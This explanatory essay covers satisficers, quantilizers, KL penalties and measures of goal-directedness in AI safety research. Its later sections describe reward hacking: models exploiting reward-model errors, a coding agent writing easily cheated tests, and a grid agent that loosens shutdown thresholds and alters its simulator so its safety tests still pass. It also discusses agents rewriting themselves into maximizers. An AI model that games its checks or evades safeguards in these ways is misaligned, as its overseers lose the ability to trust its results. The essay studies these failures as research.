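4. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier route.

Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless someone programs in a very good ban on this manoeuvre.

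The argument in the post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* doesn't fully support its title. The first three steps show that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, but it may find many other things acceptable too. The last step matters only if the satisficer prefers easy routes, and the definition doesn't include that preference. When a reader asked why an agent already above its threshold wouldn't remain a satisficer, Armstrong replied that rewriting itself was sure to meet the requirement, whereas staying the same might not.

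A reader called BruceyB then gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her threshold. Her expected total is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So before the toss, Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

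This example needs Simon's stopping rule as well as Armstrong's threshold. Refusing the nine paperclips leads to ten for certain, which also meets the threshold, so a threshold satisficer can refuse. Sally does badly because she always takes the first acceptable offer. Choosing at random between accepting and refusing would not solve this, since her expected total would still be only 8.75.

Sally could also solve the problem by choosing a complete plan in advance and sticking to it. Only a plan that refuses the nine reaches her threshold, so she would follow that plan without rewriting herself. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. But another reader pointed out that the two would still differ whenever several plans clear the threshold. For instance, if the losing prize were nine paperclips instead of eight, Sally could accept the first nine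 offered and still expect nine. The question of whether an agent would keep its own design, known as reflective stability, also arises for quantilizers, which choose at random among the best of a trusted set of actions.

The argument does not apply to a capped maximizer. If Sally's utility stops increasing at nine paperclips, she expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, because the tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her. Faced with the $10^{-100}$ gamble, she would have a strong reason not to become an ordinary maximizer, which would trade her nine certain paperclips for almost certainly none. But she is already a maximizer of a different utility function.

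A cost-sensitive searcher is also a maximizer already, once its objective includes the effort of searching. A stopping maximizer is one too until it stops, and the danger is in what it leaves behind. One reader noted that a simple way to meet a target is often to build a machine that gathers resources, and the machine may keep gathering them long after its builder has stopped.

Armstrong and a critic ended up agreeing that their dispute was about words. The critic had complained that Armstrong gave the satisficer a maximizer's utility function and imposed contentment from outside, so naturally it would discard the contentment if it could. The critic proposed putting the limit inside the utility function, so that it equals the expected number of paperclips up to 9 and stays at 9 after that. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Both accepted that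 satisficers in Armstrong's sense tend to become maximizers and that those in the critic's sense already are maximizers, and they settled on new names for two kinds of bounded maximizer.

They may have settled too soon. The critic's formula averages the paperclips before applying the limit, so it is $\min(E[U], 9)$, the same function that another reader had attributed to Armstrong's satisficer. An agent that uses it would accept the $10^{-100}$ gamble, while one whose utility function is capped at 9 would refuse. Barring the word "satisficer", as Chalmers recommends, also leaves a question that isn't about language, which is whether an agent that accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 9, and can easily rewrite itself, would usually rewrite itself. That depends on the order in which it considers its options and how it breaks ties, neither of which Armstrong's definition specifies.

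### Thresholds on several goals

Armstrong's satisficer has only one goal. A reader objected that an agent with several thresholds to meet might ruin its chances on one goal by maximizing another. Armstrong answered that two goals $U_1$ and $U_2$ with thresholds $N_1$ and $N_2$ can be combined into one by requiring

$$E[\min(U_1 - N_1,\; U_2 - N_2)] > 0$$

Any option that passes this test meets both thresholds on average, but some options that meet both on average still fail it. Suppose a coin toss decides which goal ends up 2 above its threshold and which ends up 1 below. Each goal is 0.5 above its threshold on average, but one or the other always falls short by 1, so the left-hand side is −1.

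*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies separate thresholds to language models with SITAlign, a method that requires no further training of the model. SITAlign maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, to reach set levels. It also penalizes straying far from the original model's behaviour. At each step, it takes ten candidates for the next word or word fragment, estimates the scores each would eventually lead to, and shifts probability towards the better ones.

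To check whether a threshold made sense, the researchers first generated twenty responses to each of a set of prompts and scored them for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless. The researchers then compared SITAlign with a rival method that maximizes a weighted combination of the scores, using GPT-4 to judge each method's responses against a baseline model's. SITAlign met its harmlessness threshold, and its rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than the rival's. When the threshold was on humour instead, the improvement in helpfulness was about 10%.

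The rival scored higher on the qualities subject to thresholds, as expected, because SITAlign gives up extra harmlessness for helpfulness. Whether that is a good trade depends on where the threshold is set. A threshold on an *expected* score also lets good responses offset bad ones. Equal numbers of responses at −4 and −20 average −12, although the bad half fall well short of the threshold. This is a mild version of the problem with the paperclip gamble, and Simon's 1955 requirement that every outcome be satisfactory would rule out such offsetting.

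SITAlign satisfices only on its secondary goals. It still maximizes the main score within its constraints, so that score remains exposed to Goodhart's law. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether the method reduces over-optimization of rewards.

Other recent work is closer to Simon's original idea. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026), an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of paying out. It values option $i$ at

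$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on that option, $\bar r_i$ is its average reward so far, and $S$ is the aspiration level. The agent picks the option with the highest value. With $S = 0.6$, an option that took up 80% of the trials and averaged 0.5 is worth −0.08, while one that took up 20% and averaged 0.4 is worth −0.04. The agent tries the second, even though it has done worse, because it knows less about it. Once some option's average exceeds the aspiration level, the agent tends to stick with what it has tried most.

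Adding the aspiration level $S$ to each option's value gives an estimate, $(1-\rho_i)S + \rho_i \bar r_i$, without changing which option ranks first. The aspiration level then acts like a prior belief about every option, roughly as in Bayesian statistics, and experience with an option gradually outweighs it. If the agent stops choosing an option, the estimate for that option drifts back towards the aspiration level, even though the agent has forgotten nothing.

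Shinriki and colleagues also tested an aspiration level that was out of reach. They ran 1,000 simulations with eight options and an aspiration level of 1.0, which only an option that always pays could meet. When the level was fixed, the agent never settled on an option, and its losses relative to always choosing the best one grew steadily. Letting the agent lower the level in response to evidence reduced these losses, much as Simon's account would suggest. Shinriki and colleagues also point out that if the aspiration level lies between the expected rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best is satisfactory, so satisficing and optimizing lead to the same choice.

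A system that always lowers its standards until an option passes may be a poor safeguard. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, adapt a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten in which people adjust separate aspiration levels for several goals. Their small model selects which of several proposed actions a software agent should take. Depending on the options, it can raise or hold an aspiration level, or lower one for a less important goal. Each goal has a floor that the model cannot lower, and if every proposed action falls below a floor, the model rejects them all.

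Hegelich and colleagues compared their model, which has aspiration levels built in, with a similar model that received the goals and floors as text in its prompt. Their model was right in 82.95% of 352 security tests, and the prompted model in 78.12%. On a separate set of 200 scenarios, the prompted model was right in 85.50% and theirs in 81.50%. These results don't show that building in aspiration levels makes decisions more accurate overall, but the design lets an operator trace each refusal to the floor that caused it.

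## What would make optimization mild?

A threshold satisficer may stop once it has done enough, but its definition doesn't require it to. Alignment researchers call the missing property mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes. In their stock example, an AI asked to paint one car pink does so and stops, rather than filling the galaxy with pink cars or working for tiny improvements in its car-painting score.

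People have proposed at least a dozen other names for mild optimization, among them "soft optimization", "moderate optimization", "regularized optimization", "adequate optimization", "parsimonious optimization", "minimum viable solution" and "optimehzation". "Parsimonious" suggests using few resources, "adequate" suggests a standard for the result, and "regularized" suggests a penalty during training.

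### Why one pink car is not enough

Giving an AI a goal that it can complete does not by itself make its optimization mild. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing. Its expected utility is the probability that a pink car exists, and a maximizer prefers a probability of 0.9999 to one of 0.999. It might paint spare cars in case the first one burns, and then post guards. If each extra unit of energy raises the probability slightly, the best plan uses all the energy the AI can get. The capped paperclip maximizer that keeps recounting its paperclips has the same problem.

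A threshold satisficer could instead accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. This allows it to paint one car and stop, but it could also accept a plan with a 0.99999999 chance. Armstrong argued that it may also accept a plan in which it turns itself into a maximizer. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to turn itself into, or build, a different kind of agent. The satisficer would accept remaining a satisficer, but it would just as readily accept some of the alternatives, so it isn't reflectively stable.

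An agent can stop being mild without dramatically rewriting itself. A planner takes many small steps, and at some of them picking the top-ranked candidate is just as easy as picking a decent one at random. A capable but lazy agent might also build a second AI to do the job, because that takes less effort than doing the job itself. Most people would not call the result mild if the second AI optimizes as hard as it can. A definition of mildness therefore has to cover any optimization the agent starts outside itself.

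### Five things to limit

Proposals for mild optimization differ in what they limit.

| Limit on | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search effort | The AI may plan for only one minute | The first plan it finds may be a painting robot that copies itself |
| Narrowing of outcomes | The AI may aim only for the best 1% of what would happen by default | Good results that are very unlikely by default are out of reach |
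| Departure from trusted behaviour | The AI acts much as human painters do | Human painters occasionally do harm |
| Side effects | The AI changes as little as possible apart from the car | It may go to extremes to push its impact towards zero |
| The goal itself | One car, with a probability of at least 0.95 | Extreme plans also meet the goal |

Limiting side effects and optimizing mildly are easy to confuse. An AI that minimizes its impact is still optimizing hard, and if the measure of impact has a flaw, the AI may well find and exploit it. A milder AI would be less likely to do so. But mildness alone isn't enough either, since an AI asked to paint one car pink could still choose a low-effort plan that fills the galaxy with pink cars.

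### The quantilizer

The best-known formal proposal, the quantilizer, limits departure from trusted behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution $\gamma$, which might give the probability that a human would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random in proportion to $\gamma$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under $\gamma$.

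Suppose there are ten plans, equally likely under $\gamma$, with expected utilities from 1 to 10. A quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ picks at random between the plans worth 9 and 10, so each has a probability of 1/2, five times its probability under $\gamma$. Now suppose that the plan worth 10 does 100 units of damage that the utility function omits. The expected damage is 10 units when choosing from $\gamma$, 50 for the quantilizer and 100 for a maximizer.

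The general guarantee takes two steps. Let $\pi_q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$, or by less for an action that straddles the cut-off, so

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of each action. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

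$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the costs are unknown, as long as they are never negative.

Conversely, a designer who wants this bound to hold for every possible cost function, and wants the most expected utility the bound allows, will end up with a quantilizer. For any action, some cost function puts all the cost on it, so no action may receive more than $1/q$ times its trusted probability. To get the most expected utility under that cap, the designer gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

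Suppose $q = 0.01$ and an action drawn from $\gamma$ has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic. The quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most 100 times higher, or one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%, and it is zero if none do. A maximizer is certain to cause a catastrophe if a catastrophic action ranks first.

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ applies $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits of optimization. A one-in-a-million event has 19.93 bits of improbability, and the quantilizer can remove at most 6.64 of them, which leaves 13.29 bits, or a probability of one in 10,000. Each time the designer halves $q$, the agent gains one bit of optimization and the bound on the catastrophe's probability doubles. When $q$ is one in a million, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the risk.

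These bits differ slightly from Yudkowsky's optimization power. With $\gamma$ as the default, an agent that always takes the action at exactly the 99th percentile scores the same 6.64 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But if that action had a one-in-a-billion probability under $\gamma$, the agent has made it a billion times more likely, and the action may be harmful. The guarantee depends on choosing at random. Someone who knew that all the dangerous actions were in the top 0.01% could safely exclude those and take the 99th-percentile action every time, but the quantilizer is for people who don't know which actions are dangerous.

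MIRI also suggests that quantilizers address the problem of reflective stability, because building a maximizer, which may be a good way to satisfice, isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a person would hand the task to a maximizer with a one-in-a-million chance under $\gamma$, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so with at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The switch is then unlikely but still possible, and the protection is weaker if $\gamma$ comes from people who build AI systems for a living.

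### What the guarantee needs

The first requirement is a trusted distribution that is already safe on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has checked each apple, whereas hard optimization might select the rotten one. But someone has to supply a distribution that is safe enough. If 1% of the actions people would take in a situation are catastrophic, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may take only catastrophic actions.

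The costs must also never be negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into an explicit reward $U$, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward $I$, which it doesn't. If $I$ is never positive and the demonstrations lose at most $k$ through it on average, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

$$E_{\pi_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

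Suppose $k = 0.05$, and the explicit reward averages 5 over all demonstrations, 8 over the best 10% and 9 over the best 1%. The guaranteed performance is 4.95 for plain imitation, 7.5 for $q = 0.1$ and 4 for $q = 0.01$. The middle setting has the best guarantee here, but plain imitation could have the best one if the reward varied less between demonstrations.

This guarantee fails if hidden effects can also be good. Suppose ordinary actions have unforeseen consequences worth +100 or −100 equally often, averaging zero. A quantilizer might select only those worth −100. Carey shows that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation guarantees anything. If the losses have a limit but the gains don't, either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

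Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, a learner could exploit the proxy reward. The robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward, and a learner that maximized this reward fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the maximizing learners on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better at hopping, with $q = 0.01$, but somewhat worse at the other two. The paper's claim in its abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and the trained quantilizers only approximated the ones in the theory.

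Another problem is that a quantilizer can stay within its limit on every action and still produce a very unlikely sequence of actions. Imagine a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Its trusted distribution chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ can choose either freely, since this at most doubles its probability. Suppose that another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the file as a program. The trader could then write a dangerous AI one bit at a time, producing with certainty a sequence that coin tosses would produce with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

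This cannot happen if the total cost is the sum of the costs of each trade, because the factor of $1/q$ then applies to the sum too. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes that case to an agent making a series of decisions, where an unknown penalty in the reward function replaces the unknown cost. The other solution is to quantilize once over complete plans. That restores the original guarantee, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations, so doing this directly soon becomes impractical.

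The most serious limitation concerns tasks that people can't do. If a human has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting on a cure for a disease, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find it reliably. The upper bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe is then 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. One critic similarly described a quantilizer as roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can send only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. On this view, a quantilizer of human behaviour with $q = 0.25$ is a human imitator that a superintelligence steers with two bits. It seems fairer to conclude that quantilizers suit tasks that skilled people sometimes do very well, such as car-painting, than to reject the idea entirely, as the critic did.

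### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still prefers more utility to less. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent without that preference. The agent tracks one or more quantities and must make their expected totals fall inside a set the user chooses, called the aspiration set. For example, a shopper might ask for a total of ten apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each.

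Suppose such an agent wants to bring home exactly four apples on average. The market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs. Walking always gets it there in time, while the bus does so with probability 2/3.

1. The agent works backwards to find which expected totals are feasible. From the market, it can get anything from 3 to 6 by randomizing between one pack and two. Walking therefore allows 3 to 6, and the bus allows two thirds of that, 2 to 4.
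2. It picks an action whose range includes 4. Here both do.
3. It updates its aspiration for the remaining steps. If it walks, it still needs 4 on average, so it buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. If it takes the bus, it needs 6 whenever it arrives, so it always buys two packs.

Usually only one or a few policies maximize a quantity, but many can meet an aspiration, which leaves room to choose among them on other grounds. For instance, walking gives more predictable results than the bus, because its total is always 3 or 6, while the bus yields 0 or 6.

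The flexibility also leaves room for extremes. The agent could average four apples by buying the maximum with probability 2/3 and staying at home otherwise. An agent tasked with returning the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could likewise randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Dima and colleagues therefore add safety criteria, such as avoiding states from which the agent could make events very unpredictable. They advise against having the agent minimize these criteria, since hard optimization of a safety measure can also have unintended consequences. They prefer to use the criteria as weights in a random choice among acceptable actions. A user can also limit the probabilities of events, for example by requiring at least a 95% chance of a pink car and at most a one-in-a-million chance that somebody gets hurt.

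If the aspiration set is everything above some level, the agent starts out as a threshold satisficer. But the algorithm can shrink the set as it runs, and later sets may exclude the maximum. The method guarantees that the agent meets any feasible aspiration if the environment has finitely many states, the agent has a correct model of it, and the agent never returns to a state it has left. These conditions are hard to meet outside toy problems.

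### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models already limit departure from trusted behaviour, though in a different way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to score well with a reward model and penalize it for moving away from a reference policy, often the same model before this stage of training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

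$$KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that without the penalty, a policy might exploit errors in the reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations use such a penalty. Models that over-optimize the reward may repeat themselves, switch languages or give plausible mathematical reasoning that leads to wildly wrong answers.

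The ideal solution is Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer, with the reference policy as its initial distribution. A weaker penalty corresponds to a larger $k$.

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of 6.64 bits from its trusted distribution, because it multiplies the probability of every action it might take by 100. But KL divergence is an average over actions, so another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of one action by much more. It could give a one-in-a-million catastrophe a probability of about 38%, while the quantilizer could give it at most 0.01%.

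Optimization can favor large increases in the probability of rare responses when the reward model occasionally gives extremely high scores. Moving 1% of the probability to a response that was one in a billion adds only about 0.2 bits of KL divergence. If that response's reward is a million, the average reward rises by about 10,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes catastrophic Goodhart, in which extreme rewards are common enough that the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small. It proposes using a Rényi divergence instead, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. At infinite order, the Rényi divergence depends only on the largest proportional increase, which is what $q$ limits in a quantilizer. The proposal prevents the proxy reward from growing without limit for a broad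 class of reward distributions, but it doesn't make the proxy a good measure of what people want.

The penalty also does not depend on whether a change is for better or worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers training in which an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. The penalty depends on the policy and the reference but not on which answers are correct, so it can be exactly as large for a shift towards a wrong answer as for a shift towards a right one.

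A strong penalty can also block improvement. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a mathematics model until just before its performance began to fall, then penalized departures from that version. The paper found that the penalty kept training stable only by holding the model so close to that version that it could not explore enough to improve.

Large departures from the reference policy are not always harmful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with a pessimistic one, designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses. Without a KL penalty, both produced policies that moved far from the reference, but the policy trained with the ordinary model performed badly and the one trained with the pessimistic model performed well. This suggests that distance from the reference is a proxy for the real danger, that the reward model is wrong about responses that were rare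 in its training data.

### Does mildness cost too much?

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the case for satisficers and quantilizers is that an agent needs more optimization to discover a way of cheating than to find the behaviour its designers wanted. The plan objects that optimizing less restricts all of the agent's planning and execution, with "a significant performance cost", and concludes that the approach is unlikely to improve safety enough to justify that loss.

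This judgment depends partly on how a quantilizer is defined. The plan describes it as choosing at random from the top percentiles of actions by expected value, and doesn't mention the trusted distribution. Most possible actions are useless, so if they all counted equally, even the top 1% might be poor. A quantilizer based on expert behaviour starts from competent actions and improves on them. The objection is much stronger for tasks that no expert can do, where the quantilizer has to give up either its performance or its guarantee.

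DeepMind is more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan. For example, a coding agent might write tests and then write code to pass them. If training rewards the two steps together, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. The alternative is to train each step separately and have an overseer reward tests that look useful. The overseer doesn't have to spot the cheat, because a test that makes cheating easy won't look especially useful. In experiments with language-model agents, this prevented multi-step cheating. According to the plan, most of the other methods in its section on limited optimization remain untested in frontier systems. That section doesn't discuss KL penalties, which are in everyday use, so whether the field has tried mild optimization depends on whether KL penalties count as a form of it.

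*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does count KL penalties and early stopping as ways of constraining capabilities. The paper isn't a reply to DeepMind, but its argument bears on what is lost by using them. It studies objectives that depend only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the outage count, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an incompetent agent couldn't have done either.

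Under Marklund and colleagues' assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove that some proxy, even one containing very little information, can be combined with some strength of KL penalty to produce a better outcome than having no AI, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Comparing this outcome with the unrestricted agent's full capabilities would then be misleading, because nobody could safely use those capabilities. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist. The improvement could be tiny, and developers would still have to find them. Marklund and colleagues concede that constraints reduce the value an AI system can produce, and suggest that learning people's preferences continuously might reduce the risk while sacrificing less of that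 value.

How much information is impractical depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Their lower bound is

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d(s \,\|\, \epsilon), \qquad d(s\,\|\,\epsilon) = s\log_2\frac{s}{\epsilon} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $s$ is the lowest acceptable performance, $\epsilon$ is roughly the performance an agent achieves by optimizing an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. With $s = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Developers collect far more data than that. Marklund and colleagues have much larger figures in mind, with terabytes to specify a single safe outcome and perhaps billions of outcomes to specify. Readers who doubt that safe outcomes are so rare, or so hard to describe, can accept the theorem without accepting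 that a limit is necessary.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit that doesn't need these figures. To calculate in advance where further optimization starts to do harm, developers would need an exact statement of their true goal, and if they had one they wouldn't need a proxy. The paper therefore recommends stopping training early, with a margin for safety, or using a model too small to be optimized past the danger point. Without an exact statement of the goal, it is also hard to say how large the margin should be. This limit applies to training, whereas DeepMind's objection concerns how hard a finished system optimizes when it acts, so a developer could accept both arguments by stopping training early and then letting the system plan as well as it can.

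Limits might also matter less as systems improve. An AI that does good science has to allow for errors in its own models, including the possibility that an option looks best only because of a mistake. If it is trying to learn what people value, the same caution should keep it from exploiting mistakes in its model of their values. This argument is plausible for a system that treats its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people want, but a system that only pursues a high score has no reason for this caution, however good it is at science.

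## When does a system count as goal-directed?

Anyone who warns that a system will pursue a high score regardless of the consequences assumes that the system has a goal. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system is aimed at a goal, and researchers measure it in ways that can give opposite results for the same behaviour. Many of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion about when it makes sense to say that a system has goals.

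### The intentional stance

Somebody playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the currents in its chips or from its code, but it is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as one level of explanation, which people can use when a system is too complex to predict from its physics or design. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

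The stance can be useful even to people who doubt that AI systems have minds. Levine observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do. The stance is less useful for a thermostat, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts little more than "it turns the heater on below 20 degrees".

Goals predict behaviour only together with beliefs. A mouse that turns left might want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or hate cheese and believe the cheese is on the right. Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairings fit equally well.

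### Does a coherent agent have to maximize utility?

Some researchers claim that any sufficiently capable AI system will roughly meet the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and so will behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

The usual argument is that incoherent agents lose out. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. Starting with tea, it pays to swap to cocoa, then to coffee, then back to tea, and ends up with the same drink and three pence less. Levine suggests that competition may eventually favour agents that don't do this, whether or not anyone designed them to be coherent. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with a numerical reward, may not guarantee the same result, since Levine warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as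 its own goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, report that researchers strongly disagree about whether capable systems will be coherent in this sense.

A more basic objection is that some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. Let $h$ be a complete history of what a system does, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ contains exactly the actions the system takes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

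Any system, even a robot that only twitches, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. An agent that keeps paying to trade its way back to the same cup of tea also maximizes a utility function, if we say that it enjoys going round in circles. This doesn't refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is about preferences among gambles that satisfy certain conditions. But if any utility function is allowed, knowing that a system maximizes one doesn't help us predict its behavior, because that would be true whatever the system did.

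The claim is informative only if it restricts the utility function. If utility may depend on the agent's drink and its money, but not on the sequence of swaps, then no function fits the tea drinker, because tea would need a higher utility than coffee, coffee a higher one than cocoa, and cocoa a higher one than tea. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that every measure of goal-directedness needs some way to avoid the trivial answer. One approach is to penalize complicated utility functions. They instead let an investigator define utility over variables other than the system's own actions, such as where it ends up.

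### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is a noisy optimizer of a given utility function than by assuming it acts at random.

The calculation starts with a candidate utility function. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, the investigator finds the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The result is a family of noisy optimizers, ranging from hopeless to perfect, and the investigator picks the one that predicts the actual behaviour best. For a single choice among $n$ actions, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

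$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta} \sum_a \pi(a)\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

The noisy optimizer $\pi_\beta$ is Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer with equal starting probabilities and $\beta$ in place of $k$. The paper uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the score in bits.

Suppose there are four actions, and the best has utility 1 and the others 0. A system takes the best action with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Setting $e^\beta = 7$ gives the best action a predicted probability of 7/10 and each of the others 1/10, which matches the system exactly. The score is

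$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{0.7}{0.25} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 1.04 - 0.40 = 0.64 \text{ bits}$$

| Probability of each action (best first) | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.64 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.42 |

The third system is more predictable than the second because it always makes the same mistake. This doesn't make it count as more goal-directed, since the utility function gives no reason to expect one mistake over another.

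The system in the last row never takes the best action, yet it scores 0.42 bits because $\beta$ can be negative. A strongly negative $\beta$ predicts that the system will avoid the best action and pick evenly among the other three, which is more accurate than chance. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because consistently doing badly is also unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could instead put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than random.

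MEG avoids two problems with earlier measures of optimization. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change it, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. It also doesn't count luck as optimization. A system that picks at random among these four actions has a MEG of zero, but averages half a bit on Yudkowsky's measure. But MEG's maximum is $\log_2 n$ bits per decision, so a system that makes many decisions can score higher than one that makes few, even if both choose perfectly.

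When the goal is unknown, an investigator can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both this search and scoring the true reward directly, in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. They made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, and tested an optimal policy at each width. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in natural logarithms), because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and assuming a narrower goal predicted this behavior well.

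Another experiment used policies that sometimes acted at random. When they did so 10% of the time, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility function the search found scored 26.1. A likely reason is that a noisy optimizer rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas these policies were as likely to blunder next to the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a system that pursues a goal most of the time may still score low because its errors don't fit the model.

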